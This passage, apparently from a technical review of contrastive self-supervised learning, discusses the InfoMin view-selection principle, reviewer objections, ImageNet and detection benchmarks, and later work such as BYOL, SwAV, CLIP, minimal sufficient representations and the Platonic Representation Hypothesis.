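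They tried this on STL-10, starting from RGB and from YDbDr, which separates lightness from colour and had done best among the standard colour spaces.

| How the views were made | Accuracy from RGB | Accuracy from YDbDr |
|---|---|---|
| Original channels, no generator | 81.5 ± 0.2% | 86.6 ± 0.2% |
| Generator trained only to reduce shared information | 82.4 ± 3.2% | 84.3 ± 0.5% |
| Generator trained only to keep the label | 79.9 ± 1.5% | 78.5 ± 2.3% |
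| Generator trained to do both | 86.0 ± 0.6% | 87.0 ± 0.3% |

The RGB column is the best evidence for the two-part principle. Neither goal helped much alone, but combining them added 4.5 percentage points. Labels alone cannot explain the gain, because the generator that used only labels did worse than no generator.

From YDbDr the gain was only 0.4 points. Using labels and adversarial training, the generator had more or less learned to separate lightness from colour, as Isola and his colleagues had done since the split-brain autoencoder. Tian and colleagues took this as a hint that human colour perception may be near optimal for self-supervised learning, though one set of small photographs is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

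The learned colour spaces also included views that shared too little information, which the earlier colour-space test had lacked. The generators trained without labels pushed $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ below its value for any standard colour space, and accuracy fell.

### The NeurIPS reviews

All four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Tian and colleagues recommended acceptance but raised several objections. One asked what stops the generator from finding a trivial solution, such as channels that have nothing to do with the image or with each other. The published answer is that the generator is invertible and works pixel by pixel. These properties prevent it from throwing the image away, but it can still divide the image so that the two views share too little, which tended to happen without labels.

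Later view generators needed a different safeguard. *Viewmaker Networks* (2020), posted in October, introduced a generator that is trained alongside the encoder and alters images to increase the contrastive loss. It can do more than recolour pixels. As *Multispectral Contrastive Learning with Viewmaker Networks* (2023) explains, a fixed budget limits the total size of its changes, so the view stays close to the original. The budget needs no labels, but it does not distinguish harmless changes from ones that remove the object.

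Another reviewer objected that views tuned to one task may produce representations that fail on others, and asked for a comparison with views that share every factor. In the Colorful Moving-MNIST table, which includes that comparison, sharing every factor did not produce a general-purpose representation, because the encoder learned little except the background. But the reviewer's worry was also justified, since views that shared only the digit were useless for identifying the background. Tian and colleagues accept this and argue that the best views depend on the task. They tested the learned colour spaces only on STL-10 classification, the task that had supplied the labels, so whether those views help with other tasks remains open.

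Two reviewers pointed out that $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ restates the training loss. Because $K$ is constant within each plot, the horizontal axis is the loss in reverse. One of them suspected that the curves only showed networks moving from underfitting to overfitting. This was mistaken, because each point comes from a separate, complete training run in which only the views differ. Even read as plots of the loss, the curves show that the views that are easiest to match do not train the best encoder.

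Tian and colleagues concede that $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ may be inaccurate, so the axis may not show the true mutual information. Their supplement shows how far off the estimates can be. When they trained on random crops of ImageNet photographs, the estimates ran from about 10.1 to 10.9 nats with a linear final layer, but from about 5.7 to 6.2 nats with a two-layer network in its place and a higher temperature. The crops were the same in both cases, so the true mutual information between them was also the same.

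The results of the same test fit poorly with the three regimes. A label with 1,000 possible values carries at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Accuracy peaked when the smallest permitted crop covered 20% of the photograph, and fell when crops could be as small as 8%. Yet with the linear layer the estimate was still about 10 nats at that point, and $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ is supposed to underestimate the true value. In theory, these views were still in the excess-noise regime, where sharing less should help. Small crops probably often miss the object but still share a lot of irrelevant detail. An upside-down U in $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ is therefore not evidence that the peak lies at $I(x;y)$.

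The most practical objection was that $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ is available only after training, when, as a reviewer noted, one could measure accuracy on the downstream task instead. The published paper has no real answer to this. Computing $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ requires no labels, but finding the peak does, because a value of $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ alone does not show which side of the peak it is on. The conference's meta-review accepted the paper by Tian and colleagues but still listed "limited actionable insights for developing new techniques" among its weaknesses.

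## Ranking, citations and objections, 2019 to 2026

The InfoMin paper contained one technique that others could use immediately, a recipe for data augmentation. The recipe turns one photograph into two views by random cropping, blurring and recolouring. With it, Tian and colleagues reached 73.0% in linear evaluation on ImageNet, then the highest score for a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers and about 24 million parameters. Two papers from June 2020 soon passed that score. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) reported 74.3% for a method called BYOL, and *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) reported 75.3% for one called SwAV.

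### ImageNet scores

| Method | Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Passes through ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance Discrimination | ResNet-50 | 24 | 200 | 56.5% |
| CMC | Two half-width ResNet-50s | 12 | 240 | 60.0% |
| MoCo | ResNet-50 | 24 | 200 | 60.6% |
| CMC | Two ResNet-50s | 47 | 240 | 66.2% |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 24 | 1,000 | 69.3% |
| CMC | Two double-width ResNet-50s | 188 | 240 | 70.6% |
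| MoCo v2 | ResNet-50 | 24 | 800 | 71.1% |
| InfoMin augmentation | ResNet-50 | 24 | 800 | 73.0% |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 24 | 1,000 | 74.3% |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 24 | 800 | 75.3% |
| (Supervised training) | ResNet-50 | 24 | | 76.5% |

Instance Discrimination and CMC take their negatives from a memory bank of slightly outdated representations. MoCo's stored representations are more consistent with one another because it computes them with a second network, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's. SimCLR uses the other images in the current batch as negatives, which works well only if the batch is large. It also distorts colours more strongly and puts a small nonlinear network, called a head, between the encoder and the loss. MoCo v2 adds such a head to MoCo.

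CMC's ranking depends on how one counts its two encoders. Grill and colleagues list its 66.2% among the results for a single ResNet-50, although CMC used two. At the smallest size, CMC had half the parameters of Instance Discrimination and scored 3.5 points more, but not all of that lead came from separating lightness and colour. With the Lab colour space and ordinary augmentation, this version scored 57.5%. Switching to YDbDr raised the score to 58.4%, and adding RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, raised it to 60.0%.

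Tian and colleagues argued that all the contrastive methods they compared implicitly followed the InfoMin principle. CMC starts from two augmented copies of a photograph, as Instance Discrimination does, then keeps only the lightness of one and the colour of the other. Discarding channels can only reduce the information the copies share. SimCLR's stronger distortions have a similar effect. Sharing less information explains the ranking only if the discarded information was mostly irrelevant to the labels, which the scores alone cannot show. The methods also differ in their projection heads, sources of negatives and length of training.

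### Where the 73.0% came from

The InfoMin recipe is easier to take apart, because Tian and colleagues built it up in steps. They started from MoCo with 65,536 negatives and trained for 100 passes, adding colour changes, blur and RandAugment. As the augmentation became stronger, $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ fell and accuracy rose, to 63.6% with all three. They then made three further changes:

| Change | Accuracy afterwards | Gain |
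|---|---|---|
| Add a jigsaw branch, which shuffles pieces of one view | 65.9% | 2.3 points |
| Replace the linear head with a nonlinear one | 67.3% | 1.4 points |
| Train for 800 passes instead of 100 | 73.0% | 5.7 points |

Only the jigsaw branch changes the views. It came from an earlier method called PIRL, and the nonlinear head came from SimCLR. More than half of the gain beyond 63.6% came from longer training, although the better views may have made that training more effective.

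MoCo v2 provides a fairer comparison, since it shares InfoMin's basic design and nonlinear head. MoCo v2 scored 67.5% after 200 passes and 71.1% after 800, while InfoMin scored 70.1% and 73.0%. The new augmentation therefore added roughly two to two and a half points at equal training length.

Tian and colleagues chose the recipe by trying stronger augmentations and checking accuracy on labelled images, rather than by solving the optimisation problem in the InfoMin proposition. The labels therefore guided their choice, even though they did not use them to train the encoder. Accuracy was still rising at the strongest combination of colour changes, blur and RandAugment, which they took to mean that they had not reached the sweet spot. Their recipe could run on four graphics processors in one machine, whereas SimCLR's large batches required 128 of Google's TPU chips.

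### Transfer to object detection

An encoder tuned to ImageNet might be less useful elsewhere, so Tian and colleagues also used the InfoMin encoder as the starting point for an object detector on COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and drawing boxes around them. The detector scored 40.6 with the InfoMin encoder, compared with 39.7 with supervised pretraining, 40.1 with MoCo v2 and 32.8 with random weights.

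After fine-tuning for six times as long, supervised pretraining no longer helped, but InfoMin pretraining still did. The detector scored 42.7 from random weights, 42.6 with supervised pretraining and 43.6 with the InfoMin encoder.

ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of detection results on Pascal VOC, a smaller detection data set. Instance Discrimination gave a better detector than supervised pretraining (55.2 against 53.5), although its encoder was more than 16 points worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. InfoMin scored 57.6. A ranking by linear evaluation can therefore miss strengths that matter for other tasks, and a lead of one or two points on ImageNet is little help in choosing an encoder for detection.

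### BYOL and SwAV

BYOL uses no negatives. One network receives a view and predicts the representation that a second network gives to another view of the same photograph. The second network's weights are a moving average of the first's. Both networks could make this task trivial by giving every image the same representation, but they did not as long as the first network had an extra prediction layer and the second changed slowly. When Grill and colleagues removed either feature without adding negatives, accuracy fell below 1%.

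BYOL still depends on its views, but less than SimCLR does. When Grill and colleagues removed every augmentation except cropping, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 40.3% and BYOL's from 72.5% to 59.4%. Two crops of a photograph usually have similar proportions of each colour, and these proportions differ between photographs, so a contrastive network can match crops by colour alone, the same kind of shortcut as the backgrounds in Colorful Moving-MNIST. Grill and colleagues suggest that BYOL keeps learning other features, even when colour would be enough to tell the images apart, because its target representation contains them.

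These results support the InfoMin paper's warning about shortcuts, but they also show that views do not fully explain the resulting representations. The crops were equally informative for both methods, yet SimCLR lost about twice as many points, so the harm from unwanted shared information also depends on the loss.

SwAV returned to CMC's other theme, the number of views. It learns a set of reference points called prototypes, assigns each view to them, and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from another view. It also introduced multi-crop, which adds several small, low-resolution crops to the usual two. With eight crops, CMC's full graph would have 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if both directions are counted. Multi-crop compares each of the two large crops with the other seven, for 14 comparisons. This resembles CMC's core view scheme with two core views.

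Caron and colleagues tested multi-crop separately from the rest of SwAV. In runs of 400 passes over the training data, replacing two large crops with two medium and four small ones raised SwAV from 70.1% to 74.1% and SimCLR from 68.2% to 70.6%. Supervised training fell from 76.5% to 76.0%, so the extra crops helped only when the network learned by comparing views. But multi-crop changes the kind of view as well as the number, because it matches small parts of a scene with larger ones, and either change could explain the gain. CMC's experiment with depth maps had the same ambiguity.

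Multi-crop remained in use after SwAV's record was broken. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that the later method DINO also used it. Caron and colleagues left InfoMin out of their ImageNet comparison and reported SwAV's lead over MoCo v2, which was 4.2 points. SwAV's lead over InfoMin was 2.3 points.

### CLIP's choice of a contrastive loss

The most prominent use of CMC's results was in CLIP, OpenAI's system for learning from photographs and their captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. This method scaled badly. The network learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted which words a caption contained, but not their order.

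Radford and colleagues then cited CMC as evidence that contrastive objectives can learn better representations than equivalent predictive ones. They kept the simpler text encoding but changed the task from predicting a caption's words to picking out the right caption, which made learning another four times more efficient. CLIP's test measured learning speed and CMC's had measured final accuracy, but both favored the contrastive objective, CLIP's on a much larger problem.

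CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs in batches of 32,768. In each batch, the network had to match every image with its caption and every caption with its image. CMC's two-way loss has the same form. Radford and colleagues traced the loss to earlier work on metric learning and contrastive predictive coding, not to CMC, and traced its use with images and text to a method for medical scans.

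After training, CLIP could classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible categories. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of that network's 1.28 million labelled training images. Its only augmentation was a random square crop. Captions leave out most of a photograph's fine detail, so pairing photographs with captions may already remove much of the shared detail that InfoMin needed blur and colour changes to remove. The nonlinear head, which had added 1.4 points to InfoMin, made no noticeable difference to CLIP's training efficiency. Radford and colleagues speculated that such heads suit the details of methods that learn from images alone.

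### Losing information that the views do not share

A caption may also leave out something that a later task needs. This is the main theoretical objection to learning only from shared information, and Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, made it precise. Let $T$ be the information a downstream task requires, and let $z_1^{\min}$ be the minimal sufficient representation of $v_1$, which keeps what $v_1$ shares with $v_2$ and nothing else. It follows from their first theorem that

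$$I(z_1^{\min};T)=I(v_1;T)-I(v_1;T\,|\,v_2)$$

The last term is the task information in $v_1$ that is not in $v_2$, and the minimal representation loses all of it. If $v_1$ is a colour photograph of a tomato and $v_2$ is its depth map, this term includes information about ripeness. Any other sufficient representation contains at least as much task information as the minimal one.

The theorem is consistent with the InfoMin proposition, which requires each view to contain all the label information in the full image. When that requirement is met, the last term is zero. Wang and colleagues consider what happens when it isn't, as must be the case for some tasks if one encoder is used for many. They cite as their starting point the InfoMin finding that the best views depend on the task.

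The two papers differ in what they recommend. Tian and colleagues choose views to suit a known task. Wang and colleagues assume that the task is unknown, leave the views alone, and add a term that rewards each representation for keeping more of its own input:

$$\max_{f_1,f_2}\; I(z_1;z_2)+\lambda_1 I(z_1;v_1)+\lambda_2 I(z_2;v_2)$$

The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the reward. One version of the reward trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from the representation. The other adds random noise and pushes the representations of different images apart, so that each stays identifiable. Reconstruction brings back part of the autoencoder's task as a supplement to matching.

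| Training data | Test data | SimCLR | With reconstruction | With repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.76% | 85.78% | 85.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 42.81% | 54.16% | 54.10% |
| STL-10 | STL-10 | 78.74% | 79.21% | 80.17% |
| STL-10 | Traffic signs | 80.25% | 94.73% | 87.77% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 61.01% | 61.60% | 61.37% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 59.86% | 63.56% | 61.99% |

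Consistent with the theory, the gains were small on the training data set and often large on others. With the ImageNet encoder, reconstruction raised average precision on Pascal VOC from 45.5 to 48.1. When Wang and colleagues trained plain SimCLR for longer on the two small data sets, its accuracy on other data sets fell, which they interpret as overfitting to what the views share. Too large a reward for keeping information about the input also reduced accuracy, presumably because the representation then kept more noise.

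It is less clear that real contrastive encoders are close to minimal. Wang and colleagues found that penalties designed to remove unshared information barely changed accuracy, and concluded that little such information was left. But the penalties may have been ineffective, and the Colorful Moving-MNIST results had suggested that real encoders are not minimal. The same reward also helped networks trained with labels. Repulsion raised a supervised CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on flowers from 46.14% to 53.15%. So part of the benefit may come from making representations more general, whatever the original training task. The ImageNet results are modest and start from a SimCLR baseline about eight points below the published one, because Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power for its full training.

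### Alignment, uniformity and the Platonic hypothesis

Pushing representations apart also has a purely geometric interpretation. In 2020 Tongzhou Wang and Isola described contrastive learning in terms of alignment and uniformity. The idea is visible when one writes the InfoNCE loss as two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[s(v_1,v_2^1)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s(v_1,v_2^j)}\Big]$$

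Cosine similarity ignores length, so one can picture the representations as points on a sphere. The loss falls when the two members of a positive pair have similar representations, which is called alignment. It also falls when a representation is unlike those of the other candidates, which spreads the images evenly over the sphere and is called uniformity. This account explains the loss without estimating mutual information, so it avoids the objection that a higher estimate need not mean a better representation. It leaves open which views to align, which is the question behind InfoMin.

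In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), written with Huh, Cheung and Wang at MIT, Isola returned to the idea that different views reveal a common reality. They proposed that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They cited CMC as an earlier argument of a similar kind and used contrastive learning for their mathematical example.

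In that example, the world is a series of discrete events, and a positive pair consists of two observations close together in time. A contrastive network that learns perfectly gives two observations a similarity equal, up to a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(x_a\,|\,x_b)}{P(x_a)}$$

where $P$ describes how often observations occur near each other. This is the logarithm inside the definition of mutual information, before averaging. If images and sentences each record every event without losing anything, the same events have the same probabilities in both. A network trained only on images and another trained only on sentences would then learn the same similarities. CMC, by contrast, trains its encoders together and explicitly rewards them for agreeing.

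Real images and sentences lose information, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not apply in that case. They suggest that the information two networks' inputs share limits how closely the networks can agree, a limit similar to the one on CMC's encoders. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models. They point out that CLIP does well on many purely visual tasks despite learning only what images and captions share, so the limit may not always matter in practice.

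The evidence for convergence is suggestive but not conclusive. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks also had more similar representations. Similarity between vision and language models rose with the language models' ability, but only to 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (May 2026) observes that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026) studies the hypothesis using networks that, like BYOL, predict one representation from another.
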